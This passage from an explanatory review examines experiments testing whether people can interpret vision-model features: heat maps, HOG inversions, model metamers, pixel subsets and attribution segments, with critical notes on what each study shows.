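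The scores are also limited as evidence of interpretability, because a worker could sort the heat maps correctly without knowing what any square measured. Success would show that the vectors distinguish the categories in a way people can learn to see, but not that the workers understand the features.

### People in place of one part of a person detector

In *Finding the Weakest Link in Person Detectors* (2011), Parikh and Zitnick applied the same idea to a system that finds people in photographs. The system computes HOG features, uses them to detect body parts, checks whether the parts are in plausible positions, and removes duplicate detections. They had Mechanical Turk workers do one or more of these steps in place of the machine and measured the change in average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that is high when a detector ranks real people above false alarms. The machine alone scored 0.71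 on 50 images from the INRIA collection and 0.46 on 100 harder images from PASCAL.

Workers replaced the part detector by looking at small patches of a photograph and saying whether each showed a head, a torso, a leg and so on. This raised average precision by up to 0.24 on the PASCAL images. Other workers replaced the step that checks positions. They learned from maps that showed each part in its own colour, such as red for heads and blue for torsos, and then judged from new maps whether a person was present. This brought no consistent improvement over the machine.

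This second task resembles the heat-map experiment, except that the map keeps the layout of the body, so neighbours in the picture are real neighbours. Workers also knew how bodies are arranged, yet they did not reliably beat a simple machine model that had the same part detections. This makes it less likely that arbitrary neighbours alone explain the 2010 result. The largest gain came from part detection, where people looked at patches of the photograph itself. People also removed duplicate detections better than the machine did, even when they saw only the part maps. Parikh and Zitnick leave open whether a better drawing of the parts would have helped.

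### Experiments since then

No study up to 2026 appears to have repeated the 2010 experiment with a trained network's activations drawn as patterns. The closest is *Semi-Automatic Data Annotation guided by Feature Space Projection* (Benato, Gomes and colleagues, 2020), a study of image labelling. It used an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress images and rebuild them, to turn each image into a feature vector. A method called t-SNE then plotted each vector as a dot on a flat plane, with similar vectors close together. A few dots had coloured labels, and a user labelled others based on their positions.

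For handwritten digits, 97.5% of the user's labels were correct, compared with 79.7% for a program that worked from the positions of the dots. However, the user chose which dots to label and labelled only 1,864 of the 3,325 on average, whereas the program labelled them all. The user's correct labels covered about 55% of the dots and the program's about 80%. The experiment also had only one user, who could see the original image by pointing at a dot and so could label it without using the features. The score is therefore weak evidence of whether people can read learned features from a plot.

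The study is more informative about what the plot preserves. The same program labelled 76.3% of the digits correctly from the full vectors of 128 numbers, slightly fewer than from the two coordinates of each dot. It did better with the coordinates than with the full vectors on all six datasets, although a second program did worse with them on four. Since t-SNE cannot have added information about the labels, it evidently made the existing information easier for some programs to use.

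Other researchers have tested people on abstract patterns that do not come from a vision system. In *Disentangling Abstraction from Statistical Pattern Matching in Human and Machine Learning* (2022), 800 people uncovered red tiles hidden in a grid of 49 while trying to avoid blue ones. Some grids followed a simple rule, such as symmetry. Others had similar statistics but did not come from the rule. People did better than neural networks on the grids that followed a rule and worse on the others, although only the networks had trained on the task. So whether people or machines do better on abstract patterns can depend on whether there is a rule for people to find, and a heat map of a colour histogram is unlikely to have one.

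*Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks* (2023) kept the learning task but returned to natural images. Over 120 trials with feedback, 91 people learned which of two cartoon dinosaurs would like each object as a gift. The answer depended on a single feature of the object, such as how metallic it was. With natural images, people could use what they knew about objects, which the heat maps were meant to prevent.

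*DELAUNAY* (Gontier, Jordan and Petrovici, 2022) proposes an experiment to measure how much knowledge of the visual world helps people learn categories. People and networks would learn categories of ordinary photographs, abstract paintings and images without any natural structure, such as QR codes. If people learn quickly because they know the visual world, they should need many more examples as the images become less natural, while networks trained from scratch should not. The paper supplies 11,503 images of abstract art by 53 artists for the abstract-painting condition, and reports that a network identified the artist 29.7% of the time. Gontier and colleagues have not published results for people.

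## People naming objects in images rebuilt from features

The workers who classified heat maps had to learn every category from scratch. If a program turns the vector back into something like a photograph, people can use what they already know about objects. *HOGgles* (2013), by Vondrick, Khosla and colleagues, tested how well this works, and Vondrick and colleagues extended the work in a longer 2015 paper.

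Both papers test people on HOG, hand-designed features that count edge directions in small cells of an image. In a common version, each cell covers 8 by 8 pixels and has 31 numbers, so a window of 80 by 80 pixels becomes a vector of 3,100 numbers. Dosovitskiy and Brox note that such a vector lacks the exact positions of edges. They add that it lacks absolute brightness, because HOG records only changes in brightness, and exact edge strengths, because HOG rescales them.

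Researchers usually inspected HOG vectors as glyphs, which are black-and-white diagrams with a small star of strokes in each cell. The brighter a stroke, the more edges run in its direction.

### From a HOG vector back to a picture

The main method of Vondrick and colleagues uses a paired dictionary, a list of about 1,000 image patterns, each matched with a pattern of HOG values. It describes an image x and its feature vector φ as

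x = Uα and φ = Vα

The columns of U are the image patterns, the columns of V are the matching HOG patterns, and α lists one weight for each pair. Both equations use the same weights, so the program can rebuild an image from φ alone. It finds weights that reproduce φ from the HOG patterns, then applies them to the image patterns. If φ is roughly 0.8 times HOG pattern 12 plus 0.3 times HOG pattern 407, the picture is 0.8 times image pattern 12 plus 0.3 times image pattern 407.

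To learn the dictionary, the program takes about a million patches of photographs with their HOG vectors and looks for the U, V and weights that minimise

Σᵢ ( ‖xᵢ − Uαᵢ‖² + ‖φᵢ − Vαᵢ‖² )

The first term is the error in rebuilding patch i, and the second is the error in rebuilding its HOG vector. A limit on the total size of the weights keeps most of them at zero, which makes the pictures less blurred. Learning takes a few hours, and the program can then invert a vector in under two seconds. The HOG vector of two overlaid patterns is not the sum of their separate vectors, so the two equations hold only approximately and the picture can lose some of what the vector contains.

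The dictionary also adds information about how photographs usually look. When Vondrick and colleagues trained it on colour images, it often gave grass and sky the right colours, although HOG does not explicitly record colour, but it coloured man-made objects arbitrarily. The human experiments used greyscale pictures, which the researchers found easier for people to understand.

They compared the paired dictionary with three simpler methods:

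- Exemplar LDA trains a detector to find patches whose HOG vectors resemble the given one, runs it over a large collection of photographs, and averages the patches with the highest scores. The collection excluded the object's own category, so the picture rebuilt from a sheep's vector is an average of other things.
- Ridge regression computes the most likely image on the assumption that pixels and HOG values follow a joint normal distribution.
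- Direct optimisation searches for an image whose own HOG vector is close to the given one, using only images built from a fixed set of patterns.

### Choosing among 20 categories

Vondrick and colleagues took 2,000 windows, each framing one object, from PASCAL photographs and inverted their HOG vectors. Mechanical Turk workers chose one of 20 categories for each resulting picture. Three workers saw each window, and all workers had taken a training course and passed a qualification test. Workers also classified glyphs, as did PhD students in computer vision at MIT.

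The table gives the mean accuracy for each kind of picture, with chance at 5%. It also gives the normalised cross-correlation between the pictures and the original images, which measures how well their patterns of light and dark match, ignoring overall brightness and contrast. A perfect match scores 1.

| Picture made from the HOG vector | Correct answers | Match with original pixels |
|---|---|---|
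| Paired dictionary | 38.3% | 0.637 |
| Direct optimisation | 35.5% | 0.620 |
| Exemplar LDA | 28.2% | 0.671 |
| Ridge regression | 25.8% | 0.656 |
| Glyph, shown to PhD students | 23.3% | – |
| Glyph, shown to workers | 19.1% | – |

Each mean gives every category equal weight, so a worker who always named the most common category would still score only 5%. All the pictures therefore helped people identify the objects. As with the bars and heat maps, the type of picture made a large difference. Workers correctly named twice as many objects from the paired-dictionary pictures as from the glyphs.

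Experience with glyphs made at most a small difference. The students scored four points higher than the workers, but this could plausibly be chance, because the students probably gave few answers. Their scores in individual categories, such as 5.9% and 11.8%, match one and two correct answers out of 17.

Recognition rates varied widely between categories. With the paired dictionary, workers recognised 68% of televisions and 68% of people, but only 25% of sheep and 9% of potted plants. They did better with direct optimisation on nine of the 20 categories, including cats (38% against 20%). Workers recognised bicycles best from the glyph, probably because wheels produce an unusual circle of edges.

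Workers never named the objects in the original windows, so it is unclear how far 38% falls below what they would have scored on the photographs. The papers also give no score for a machine choosing among the same 20 categories for the same windows.

The two methods with the best pixel match had the lowest human scores of the four. Ridge regression in effect averages all the slightly shifted images that fit the same HOG vector. The average is rarely far from the original at any one pixel, but it has no sharp edges. Direct optimisation produces a single version, which keeps fine detail but adds noise. For cats, exemplar LDA had the best pixel match of any method (0.749), but workers recognised only 22% of its pictures.

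*Privacy Assessment on Reconstructed Images* (Sun, Gazagnadou and colleagues, 2023) found a similar mismatch on a larger scale. Its images were rebuilt from gradients rather than feature vectors. Gradients are the numbers used to adjust a network's weights after it processes a training image. People tried to name the objects in images rebuilt from 14 classifiers, choosing from 20 candidates or "none". The researchers ranked the classifiers by how many images people recognised, then by standard measures of similarity to the originals. Kendall's rank correlation with the human ranking, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.29 for structural similarity and 0.40 for a measure that compares network features.

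### Categories that are hard for people and detectors

Human accuracy in the naming experiment also correlated with the performance of a leading HOG-based detector, with a rank correlation of 0.77 across the 20 categories. Vondrick and colleagues write that people can predict how well a detector will perform by looking only at HOG pictures, but the workers made no predictions. They named objects, and the researchers compared the results afterwards.

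With only 20 categories, a 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about 0.5 to 0.9. Objects that vary greatly in shape, or are often hidden behind other things, may also be hard for both people and the detector, whatever features are used. The correlation would have been better evidence that HOG was the cause if people's accuracy on the original photographs had correlated less strongly with the detector's performance.

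### People as object detectors

In the second experiment, people replaced the classifier in an object detector called the deformable parts model (DPM). DPM compares HOG features with a template for the whole object and with templates for parts that can move slightly. For each of four categories, Vondrick and colleagues collected about 5,000 image windows that DPM had scored highly, about 20% of which contained the object.

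Workers saw the paired-dictionary picture of each window, at the resolution that DPM used, and said whether it showed the object. Twenty-five workers judged each window, and its score was the share who said yes. The table compares the average precision of the two rankings, which would be about 0.2 for a random order.

| Category | People with HOG pictures | DPM with HOG vectors | People with original photographs |
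|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.78 | 0.58 | not tested |
| Chair | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.96 |
| Car | 0.83 | 0.87 | not tested |
| Person | 0.69 | 0.79 | not tested |

The choice of windows favours people, because the false alarms were included for scoring highly with DPM, while no windows were chosen because people tend to get them wrong. Pooling 25 answers probably also gave a better ranking than one person could. People with HOG pictures therefore might not beat DPM at searching whole photographs for cats. But the experiment does show that the HOG vectors of cats and chairs contain information that DPM failed to use, since everything the workers knew about a particular window came from its vector.

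The cat windows included about 4,000 high-scoring false alarms, and people separated them from real cats much better than DPM did using the same features. A better learner could therefore have removed some of those errors, which weakens another claim in the two papers. Vondrick and colleagues inverted some of DPM's most confident false alarms, including the sea water that it had marked as a car, and found that the pictures looked like real cars, chairs and people. They infer that a better learning algorithm or more data would probably not remove these errors, which may be right for the examples they show.

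### Are people ideal learners?

Vondrick and colleagues call people "the ideal learning agent". On this view, if people have trouble with HOG pictures, the features must be the cause, and the fall from 0.96 to 0.63 for chairs shows how much information HOG discards. They conclude that DPM was probably close to the best performance HOG allows and that researchers should work on better features.

The results for cars and people contradict the premise that humans are ideal learners, who would do at least as well as any other learner with the same information. DPM ranked both categories better than the workers did. Vondrick and colleagues treat the small difference for cars as a tie. For the person category, they suggest that people are good at imagining human figures in abstract drawings. This is plausible, but it is a weakness of the human learner that better features might not fix.

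The gap for chairs may also have causes besides HOG. The picture may not have shown what the vector contains, or the workers may have been unable to interpret the picture. The papers report no controls that would separate these explanations, such as a machine trained on the pictures.

There is good evidence that the pictures lost some detail. Vondrick and colleagues also tried a program that draws random triangles and keeps each one only if it improves the reconstruction. After the program had run for a few days on a single image, its reconstruction showed fine detail that the paired dictionary had missed. The detection experiment used the paired dictionary for cats, even though workers had recognised nearly twice as many cats with direct optimisation. The human score of 0.78 for cats may therefore be well below what people could achieve with the best available pictures.

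Dosovitskiy and Brox later trained a neural network to invert HOG. Its reconstruction error was 0.24, compared with 0.61 for the paired dictionary, on a scale where 0 is a perfect reconstruction and 1 is the average distance between two different photographs. But they had trained the network to minimise pixel error, and the naming experiment shows that a better pixel match does not necessarily help people name objects. Nobody appears to have tested people on the network's pictures.

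The advice to build better features worked, and by 2015 Vondrick and colleagues could cite detectors that had improved by using richer ones. The improvement does not confirm their argument about people, because the new detectors also used different learning methods and much more training data.

### What a realistic picture adds

People learned poorly from heat maps, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they are ideal learners but compatible with their good scores on cats and chairs. A worker who labels a blurred shape "cat" learned about cats long before the experiment. The HOG experiments mainly tested recognition, so they provide little evidence about how well people learn from feature vectors.

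A realistic picture draws on two sources of outside knowledge. The dictionary, learned from a million patches, captures which images tend to produce which HOG values, and the person knows what cats look like. Neither adds information about a particular window, but both can make its vector easier to use. For example, Dosovitskiy and Brox found that their network restored light and dark regions well, although HOG removes absolute brightness. Making the original image ten times brighter hardly changed the reconstruction, so the network presumably estimated brightness from the pattern of edges and from what photographs usually look like.

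Such knowledge can also lead people to see things that are not there. Vondrick, Pirsiavash and colleagues (2014), in *Learning visual biases from human imagination*, showed workers pictures that contained no objects at all. They drew 150,000 feature vectors at random, inverted them, and asked workers whether each picture showed a given object, such as a car. From the answers they computed

c = μ_A − μ_B

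where μ_A is the average of the vectors in which workers saw the object and μ_B is the average of the others. They then used c as the weights of a classifier for real photographs. For televisions, the average precision was 0.27 with HOG, against 0.026 for chance. Some results were much weaker: for bottles, features from a convolutional network gave 0.060 against 0.045. People's answers to noise were therefore far from random. They also varied with experience. When workers looked for sports balls, the average for those in India showed a red ball, like a cricket ball, and the average for those in the United States a brown or orange one.

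In a naming test, expectations like these will sometimes make people report an object that the features do not indicate. The workers' 68% accuracy on pictures of people in the first experiment may partly reflect a readiness to answer "person" whenever a picture is unclear. The accuracies by category are not enough to test this, because they do not include how often workers answered "person" for pictures of other things.

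### The missing test with deep features

The noise experiment included features from a convolutional network, but its pictures had no right answers. The naming and detection experiments used only HOG. In the 2015 paper, Vondrick and colleagues also show pictures they rebuilt from the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, which are blurry but keep some of the shapes and colours of the originals. They did not ask workers to name these pictures, and say they concentrated on HOG because of their budget. No later study appears to have asked people to name everyday objects in images rebuilt from the features of a deep classifier.

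The closest human test uses faces instead of objects. In *Assessing Privacy Risks from Feature Vector Reconstruction Attacks*, Wenger, Falzon and colleagues (2022) used four methods to rebuild faces from the feature vectors of a face-recognition network. They asked 200 participants to match each rebuilt face to one of five photographs, which a recognition system had selected as the most similar. On average, participants found about half of the matches. The paper's chance baseline is 20%, which is approximate because participants could choose several photographs or none.

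Participants matched faces best with the Eigenfaces method, but they expressed some confidence in only 85% of those answers, compared with 92% and 94% for two methods that produced clearer faces. Wenger and colleagues suspect that the higher image quality made people more confident. Matching faces is easier than naming in one respect, since participants only had to compare faces in front of them.

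Other human studies of rebuilt faces are less informative. *DiffMI* (2025) set a similar matching task but had only ten participants. *Label-Only Model Inversion Attacks via Knowledge Transfer* (2023) showed people two rebuilt faces and asked which looked more like a given person. The answers show which method did better, but not whether either face was a good likeness.

For everyday objects, researchers have mostly relied on automatic measures. Mahendran and Vedaldi measured how closely the rebuilt image's features matched the original feature vector. *Visualizing Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Natural Pre-Images* (2015) also checked whether the network's classification stayed the same. *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers* (2021) argues that earlier reconstructions from a network's final outputs were poor because of weak inversion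 methods rather than missing information. If that is right, a human test using those reconstructions would have underestimated how much information the outputs hold, as happened with HOG when people were shown the glyph.

Recent methods produce much better pictures. In *What Your Features Reveal*, Ren, He and colleagues (2025) trained an inversion program on only 4,096 photographs and their features. The program includes Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. They used the classifier ResNet-50, rather than people, to name the rebuilt objects. It gave the correct ImageNet label for 71.3% of the pictures rebuilt from an early layer of ResNet-50, 36.8% of those from a late layer, and 28.8% of those from AlexNet.

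Their results also show that images with less accurate pixels can be easier for a classifier to recognise. On AlexNet, an older method scored lower than a rival on a standard measure of pixel accuracy (15.45 against 18.65, where higher is better), but the classifier correctly labelled about four times as many of its images (16.1% against 4.1%).

Some classifiers stand in for people better than others. Sun and colleagues used two to evaluate their rebuilt images. The rank correlation with human judgements was 0.70 for the classifier with 82% accuracy and 0.50 for the one with 65% accuracy. Ren and colleagues inverted ResNet-50 and evaluated the resulting images with a classifier of the same design. An image may preserve what such a network responds to and still be unrecognisable to people, as some images matched to deep-network activations are.

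## People classifying images that keep only what a network uses

The programs that rebuilt images from feature vectors also used knowledge of what photographs usually look like, which helped people recognise the results. Model metamers are synthetic images made without that knowledge. Each gives nearly the same activations as a natural image at a chosen layer, but need not otherwise resemble a photograph. The name comes from perception research, where metamers are physically different stimuli, such as two mixtures of light, that people cannot tell apart.

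Feather, Durango and colleagues (2019), in *Metamers of neural networks reveal divergence from human perceptual systems*, synthesised metamers for networks that process images and sounds. A metamer is an input made to produce the same response in a network as an original image or sound. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, then asked people to classify metamers from more than 25 vision networks. An invariance is a change to an image that leaves a system's response the same. If a network's invariances match people's, people should still see a dog in a metamer of a dog photograph, even though it may differ from the original in many ways.

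### Making a metamer

Feather and colleagues first ran a photograph through the network and recorded its activations, A, at the chosen layer. They then started from an image of random noise, with activations A′, and changed its pixels step by step to reduce

‖A − A′‖ / ‖A‖

Each search took 24,000 steps, and the maximum step size halved every 3,000 steps. The method is essentially Mahendran and Vedaldi's feature inversion without the regulariser.

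In these networks, everything after the matched layer depends only on that layer's activations. If two images produce closely matching activations there, they also produce closely matching activations in all later layers and receive the same label. Their activations in earlier layers can be quite different. Feather and colleagues discarded any metamer that the network labelled differently from its photograph, or whose activations did not match the photograph's much better than those of randomly paired images match each other. The network's accuracy on the remaining metamers is therefore about the same as on the original photographs.

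### People's accuracy falls with depth

On each trial, participants saw an image for 300 milliseconds, then a noise pattern, and then chose one of 16 categories, such as bear, clock or truck. Guessing would be right 6.25% of the time. The metamers came from 400 photographs, and each participant saw only one version of each photograph, so nobody could recognise a metamer from its original. Feather and colleagues ran 12 of these experiments on Mechanical Turk, most with about 20 participants, and analysed the answers of 270 people in all. In an earlier laboratory pilot, people classified 88.8% of ordinary photographs correctly, and the online participants did at least as well.

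People easily recognised metamers from early layers, which look much like the original photographs. Their accuracy fell for metamers from deeper layers and was close to chance for those from the last layers. This happened with all ten standard networks in the first two experiments, including the five trained on larger datasets. Many of the late metamers look like noise, and people's mistakes on them had no detectable pattern, so the wrong answers gave no clue to the correct category.

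Feather and colleagues found the same decline in four networks that learned their features without category labels. Training networks on images with altered textures, which makes them rely more on shape, did not help either. Two networks trained to recognise spoken words gave similar results when people listened to their metamers.

Late layers contain enough information to identify the category, because the network gets its label from them. The metamer must contain that information too, since the network can also classify the metamer. People's low scores therefore show that they cannot use the information, not that it is missing. Most other networks cannot use it either. When Feather and colleagues gave them late-layer metamers from a standard ResNet-50, they generally failed to recognise them. Across 219 layers of many networks, people's accuracy on a layer's metamers correlated strongly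 with the average accuracy of other networks. A late metamer therefore holds category information in a form that depends on the weights of one particular network.

### Adversarial training makes metamers easier to recognise

A change too small for people to notice can make a network mislabel an image. Adversarial training defends against this by finding such a change for the current network at each training step, then teaching the network to give the altered image its original label.

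People recognised metamers from all five adversarially trained vision networks better than those from standard networks of the same design. Training with random image changes of the same size as the adversarial ones did not have this effect, so the improvement does not come simply from training on noisy images. Metamers from the late stages of the adversarially trained networks were still harder to recognise than photographs. Feather and colleagues note that offering only 16 categories inflates the scores, because people can beat chance even when an image is badly distorted.

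A network's resistance to adversarial changes does not seem to be what makes its metamers recognisable. Across 26 vision networks, resistance and recognisability had a rank correlation of 0.73, but most of that correlation came from the difference between networks with and without adversarial training. In a separate set of 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant.

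Feather and colleagues also compared two modified versions of AlexNet that resisted adversarial changes about equally well. One smooths its activations before skipping positions, because Olah and colleagues had linked such skipping to checkerboard patterns in synthetic images. The other begins with filters modelled on the visual cortex. People recognised metamers from the smoothing network much better than those from the other, mainly at the middle layers.

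### The method of synthesis changes the answer

Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?*, noticed that earlier studies disagreed about whether late layers have human-like invariances, and suspected that this was because the studies made their images differently. They compared three versions of the search. Each minimises the sum of a regulariser, R, and the distance that Feather and colleagues used. The regulariser-free version sets R to zero, as Feather and colleagues did. The "human-leaning" version uses regularisers like those common in feature visualisation, which favour smooth images. In the adversarial version, R favours images that look different from the photograph.

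Nanda and colleagues tested people on the regulariser-free images with two matching tasks, neither of which required naming anything. In one, Mechanical Turk workers said whether a synthetic image looked more like the photograph or more like the noise that the search started from (chance 50%). In the other, they matched each synthetic image to one of three photographs (chance 33%). The table gives the results for networks trained on ImageNet.

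| Network | Training | Chose the photograph over the noise | Matched the right photograph of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Standard | 0.0% | 33.3% |
| ResNet-50 | Standard | 5.3% | 38.4% |
| VGG16 | Standard | 0.0% | 34.0% |
| ResNet-18 | Adversarial | 93.2% | 96.0% |
| ResNet-50 | Adversarial | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| VGG16 | Adversarial | 95.5% | 91.8% |

Scores near zero in the first task, far below chance, mean that workers consistently thought the images from standard networks looked like noise. A worker can match an image to a photograph by its colours and layout without knowing what it shows, so the high scores for adversarially trained networks are compatible with the incomplete recognition that Feather and colleagues found. Workers still matched 88% to 97% of these networks' images when Nanda and colleagues made the three photographs similar to one another. Adversarial training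 was less effective for a VGG16 network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten categories. Workers chose the photograph over the noise for only 39% of the network's images.

The other two versions of the search can reverse these results. With the human-leaning regulariser, even the images from a standard ResNet-50 contained some of the photograph's colour patterns. With the adversarial regulariser, even adversarially trained networks processed some images like the photograph although the images looked nothing like it. Nanda and colleagues conclude that, in the worst case, every network shares almost no invariances with people.

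This conclusion depends on LPIPS, an automatic measure of how different two images look, which Nanda and colleagues used in place of people. LPIPS ranked the networks much as people did, but its scores were sometimes far lower than theirs. For the adversarially trained ResNet-50, LPIPS selected the photograph over the noise only 53.6% of the time, compared with 99.5% for people. The adversarial search also works by increasing the LPIPS distance from the photograph, which partly explains the poor LPIPS scores. People might well recognise more of these images than those scores suggest.

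Nanda and colleagues recommend the regulariser-free version for comparing networks. Feather and colleagues also avoid regularisers, because they argue that these hide the differences the test is meant to reveal. When they added one that favours smooth images, people recognised more of the metamers from a standard AlexNet, but fewer than from an adversarially trained one. The activations also tended to match less well. Feature visualisation routinely uses such regularisers, so some of what makes its pictures readable comes from the regulariser rather than the network.

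Searching without a regulariser also introduces bias, because it finds only some of the matching images. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) searches for invariances without using derivatives. For late layers of standard networks, other networks recognised its images far more often than they recognised metamers, although its images differed more from the original photographs. So these layers are also invariant to large changes that leave an object recognisable. The observers were networks, not people, but the strong correlation that Feather and colleagues found suggests that people would probably agree.

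### What an unrecognisable metamer means

People may fail because the network classifies photographs using patterns that people do not use. Another possible explanation is that the search changes the image in ways that photographs never vary, and training does not prepare the network to respond sensibly to such changes.

An input image for AlexNet consists of about 155,000 numbers, but some of the network's later layers have only 4,096 outputs, so the search could end at many different images. If such a layer were simply a set of weighted sums of the pixels, each step of the search would add some combination of 4,096 fixed patterns to the image. The image would keep its starting noise in the remaining 151,000 or so independent directions.

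Real networks are not linear, so this is only a rough guide to why metamers from late layers look like noise. It also cannot be the full explanation, because adversarial training makes metamers more recognisable without changing the size of any layer.

Other networks don't recognise the metamers, which favours the second explanation. If standard networks all relied on the same patterns that people miss, they should recognise one another's metamers. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) adds evidence from a search that switches between several networks every few steps, so that the final image has to match the photograph's activations in all of them. The paper reports that this can produce natural-looking, recognisable metamers even for late layers, whereas those from single networks remain unrecognisable. Much of the strangeness of an ordinary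 metamer therefore seems to come from the peculiarities of one network.

People may have such peculiarities too. Feather and colleagues note that nobody can synthesise a metamer for a particular person's visual system in the same way, because the search needs access to its internal responses. *MAME* proposes a search guided by people's perceptual feedback instead. Feather and colleagues doubt that such peculiarities are unavoidable, since changes to training and design reduced them in networks.

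A metamer from a late layer is thus good evidence that a network's dog category includes images that no person would call a dog, but weaker evidence about how the network recognises dogs in photographs. Passing the test would not prove much either. A system that copied its input unchanged would pass perfectly, because its only metamer for a photograph is the photograph itself.

### Five per cent of the pixels

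In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) kept some of a photograph's own pixels and blanked out the rest, rather than synthesising an image. Their program repeatedly removes the pixel whose loss least reduces the network's confidence in its original label, so the pixels that best sustain that label are removed last. A sufficient input subset is a minimal set of pixels that keeps the confidence above a chosen threshold.

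Carter and colleagues used three networks trained on CIFAR-10, whose photographs have only 1,024 pixels each. On average, the networks needed between 2.2% and 2.5% of the pixels, or about 25, to reach 99% confidence. Carter and colleagues say a network "overinterprets" when it finds strong evidence for a category in pixels that seem meaningless to people.

Carter and colleagues gave four volunteers 100 photographs, ten from each category, that the networks had classified correctly and with high confidence. Without seeing any training examples, the volunteers chose one of ten categories (chance 10%) for each photograph with 5% of its pixels, then with 30%, then with 50%. Their mean accuracy was 19.2%, 40.0% and 68.2%, compared with about 94% for complete photographs in an earlier test. Carter and colleagues suggest that colour helped people beat chance with only 5% of the pixels, since blue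 pixels make an aeroplane, a ship or a bird more likely.

The next table compares the volunteers with several networks on the 5% subsets. The networks' scores are for the whole CIFAR-10 test set, and the volunteers' subsets came from earlier versions of the three networks.

| Who classified the 5% subsets | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Four people | 19.2% |
| The ResNet-18 that chose the pixels | 94.8% |
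| Another ResNet-18, trained on complete photographs | 25.8% |
| VGG16, trained on complete photographs | 27.5% |
| ResNet-20, trained on complete photographs | 29.2% |
| ResNet-20, newly trained on subsets chosen by a ResNet-18 | 94.9% |
| Networks trained and tested on randomly chosen pixels | 50–54% |

The program picked pixels to suit one network, so the gap of about 75 percentage points between that network and people is misleading. Other networks that had trained only on complete photographs were in a position more like the volunteers', and they scored only seven to ten points higher than people did. As with metamers, other networks share much of people's difficulty.

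Carter and colleagues argue that the subsets still contain real statistical patterns, because new networks could learn to classify them almost perfectly. But the program chose the pixels after the first network had processed the whole photograph, so which pixels it kept can carry information about that network's answer. If the program tended to keep pixels at the top for ships and at the bottom for frogs, a new network could learn to classify the subsets from the pixels' positions alone.

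The results for ResNet-20 suggest that something like this happened. It scored 92.5% when trained and tested on complete photographs, but 94.9% with only the 5% of pixels selected using a ResNet-18. That is close to the 95.2% that a ResNet-18 scored on complete photographs. A few pixels cannot contain more information about the category than the whole photograph, so ResNet-20 probably benefited from the ResNet-18's selection. Carter and colleagues based the selection on the ResNet-18's predicted label, not the true one, to avoid revealing the right answer for misclassified photographs, but the problem remains because the prediction is right about 95% of the time.

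Random pixels avoid this problem, and networks trained on them still scored 50% or more. On ImageNet, with 1,000 categories, a network trained on a random 10% of each photograph's pixels reached 64.5% accuracy, compared with 77.2% for a network of the same design trained on complete photographs. Scattered pixels therefore contain a good deal of information that networks can learn to use. We don't know whether people could learn to use it too, because the volunteers had no practice with feedback.

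The experiment also only partly avoids the problem of unnatural images. Each remaining pixel comes from a real photograph, but a few dots on a blank background are unlike anything in the training data. On average, the networks were slightly more confident about these images than about the full photographs, but this does not prove that the same pixels determined the label in the full photographs.

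Some of the ImageNet examples are easier to relate to ordinary photographs. The pixels that were enough for the network to reach 90% confidence lay mostly on the plate and table for a pizza, and included bamboo for a giant panda. The network may be using surroundings that often accompany the object. A person would understand these surroundings but might not count them as evidence of a pizza. Carter and colleagues did not test people on these images.

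### Segments chosen by attribution maps

Connected patches of a photograph are easier for people to interpret than scattered dots. Müller, Thoß and colleagues, in *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder* (2024), compared patches chosen by two attribution methods with patches chosen by people. They used 60 photographs, 20 each of objects (lighthouses and windmills), indoor scenes (offices and dining rooms) and landscapes (deserts and wheat fields). They made four versions of each photograph, each showing a different 5% of the image with the rest masked in black.

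Two versions came from Grad-CAM and XRAI, methods for explaining a network's decisions, applied to a ResNet-152 trained to classify scenes. Grad-CAM combines the channels of the last convolutional layer, giving more weight to those that contributed more to the label, and enlarges the resulting map to the size of the photograph. XRAI estimates the importance of each pixel, divides the photograph into regions, and ranks the regions by the importance of their pixels. The other two versions came from 25 people in an earlier study. One showed where they had looked longest while classifying the photograph, and the other showed the areas they had outlined as most relevant.

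In the first experiment, 24 participants saw a word, such as "desert", and then a segment, and pressed a key to say whether the two matched. They matched in half of the trials, so chance is 50%. Judging a match is easier than naming the category. Participants also saw segments of the same photograph in all four versions, although Müller and colleagues varied the order. They measured errors and response times, and the table gives the mean response times in milliseconds.

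| Source of the segment | Objects | Indoor scenes | Landscapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's gaze | 881 | 980 | 1,006 |
| People's outlines | 850 | 985 | 974 |
| Grad-CAM | 980 | 938 | 987 |
| XRAI | 962 | 1,210 | 1,141 |

For indoor scenes and landscapes, people responded as quickly to Grad-CAM segments as to segments chosen by people, but were clearly slower with XRAI segments. For objects, they were slower with both methods than with the human-chosen segments, and the small difference between the two methods was not statistically significant.

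In the first experiment, a wrong label could be very easy to reject, such as "office" for a patch of sand. The second was harder because wrong labels came only from the same type of image, so participants had to tell deserts from wheat fields, for example. In the third, participants rated how well each segment depicted its category. Müller and colleagues conclude that Grad-CAM segments were easy to interpret for indoor scenes and landscapes but not for objects, and that the reverse was true of XRAI. The response times in the first experiment support the conclusion about scenes but do not show an advantage for XRAI with objects, so that claim must rest on the other measures.

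The reversal makes sense given what people need to recognise each kind of image. A lighthouse occupies one area, so a method that selects whole regions can show most of it. Grad-CAM tended to highlight only the lower part of lighthouses and windmills, or other objects nearby. To recognise a room, people rely more on how several objects go together, and a single region may leave out most of them. For example, XRAI sometimes chose a window to explain "dining room". In a landscape, large parts of the image are about equally informative, and Müller and colleagues had expected all four kinds of segment to work equally well, but people responded slowly to the XRAI segments.

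Müller and colleagues also had the ResNet classify the same segments. The same attribution segments were mostly easy or hard for both people and the network. If the hard segments had contained what the network used, but in a form people could not recognise, the network should have succeeded where people failed. Since both had trouble, the attribution method more likely missed something the network needs. The black mask may also have disrupted the network, which had trained on photographs without masks.

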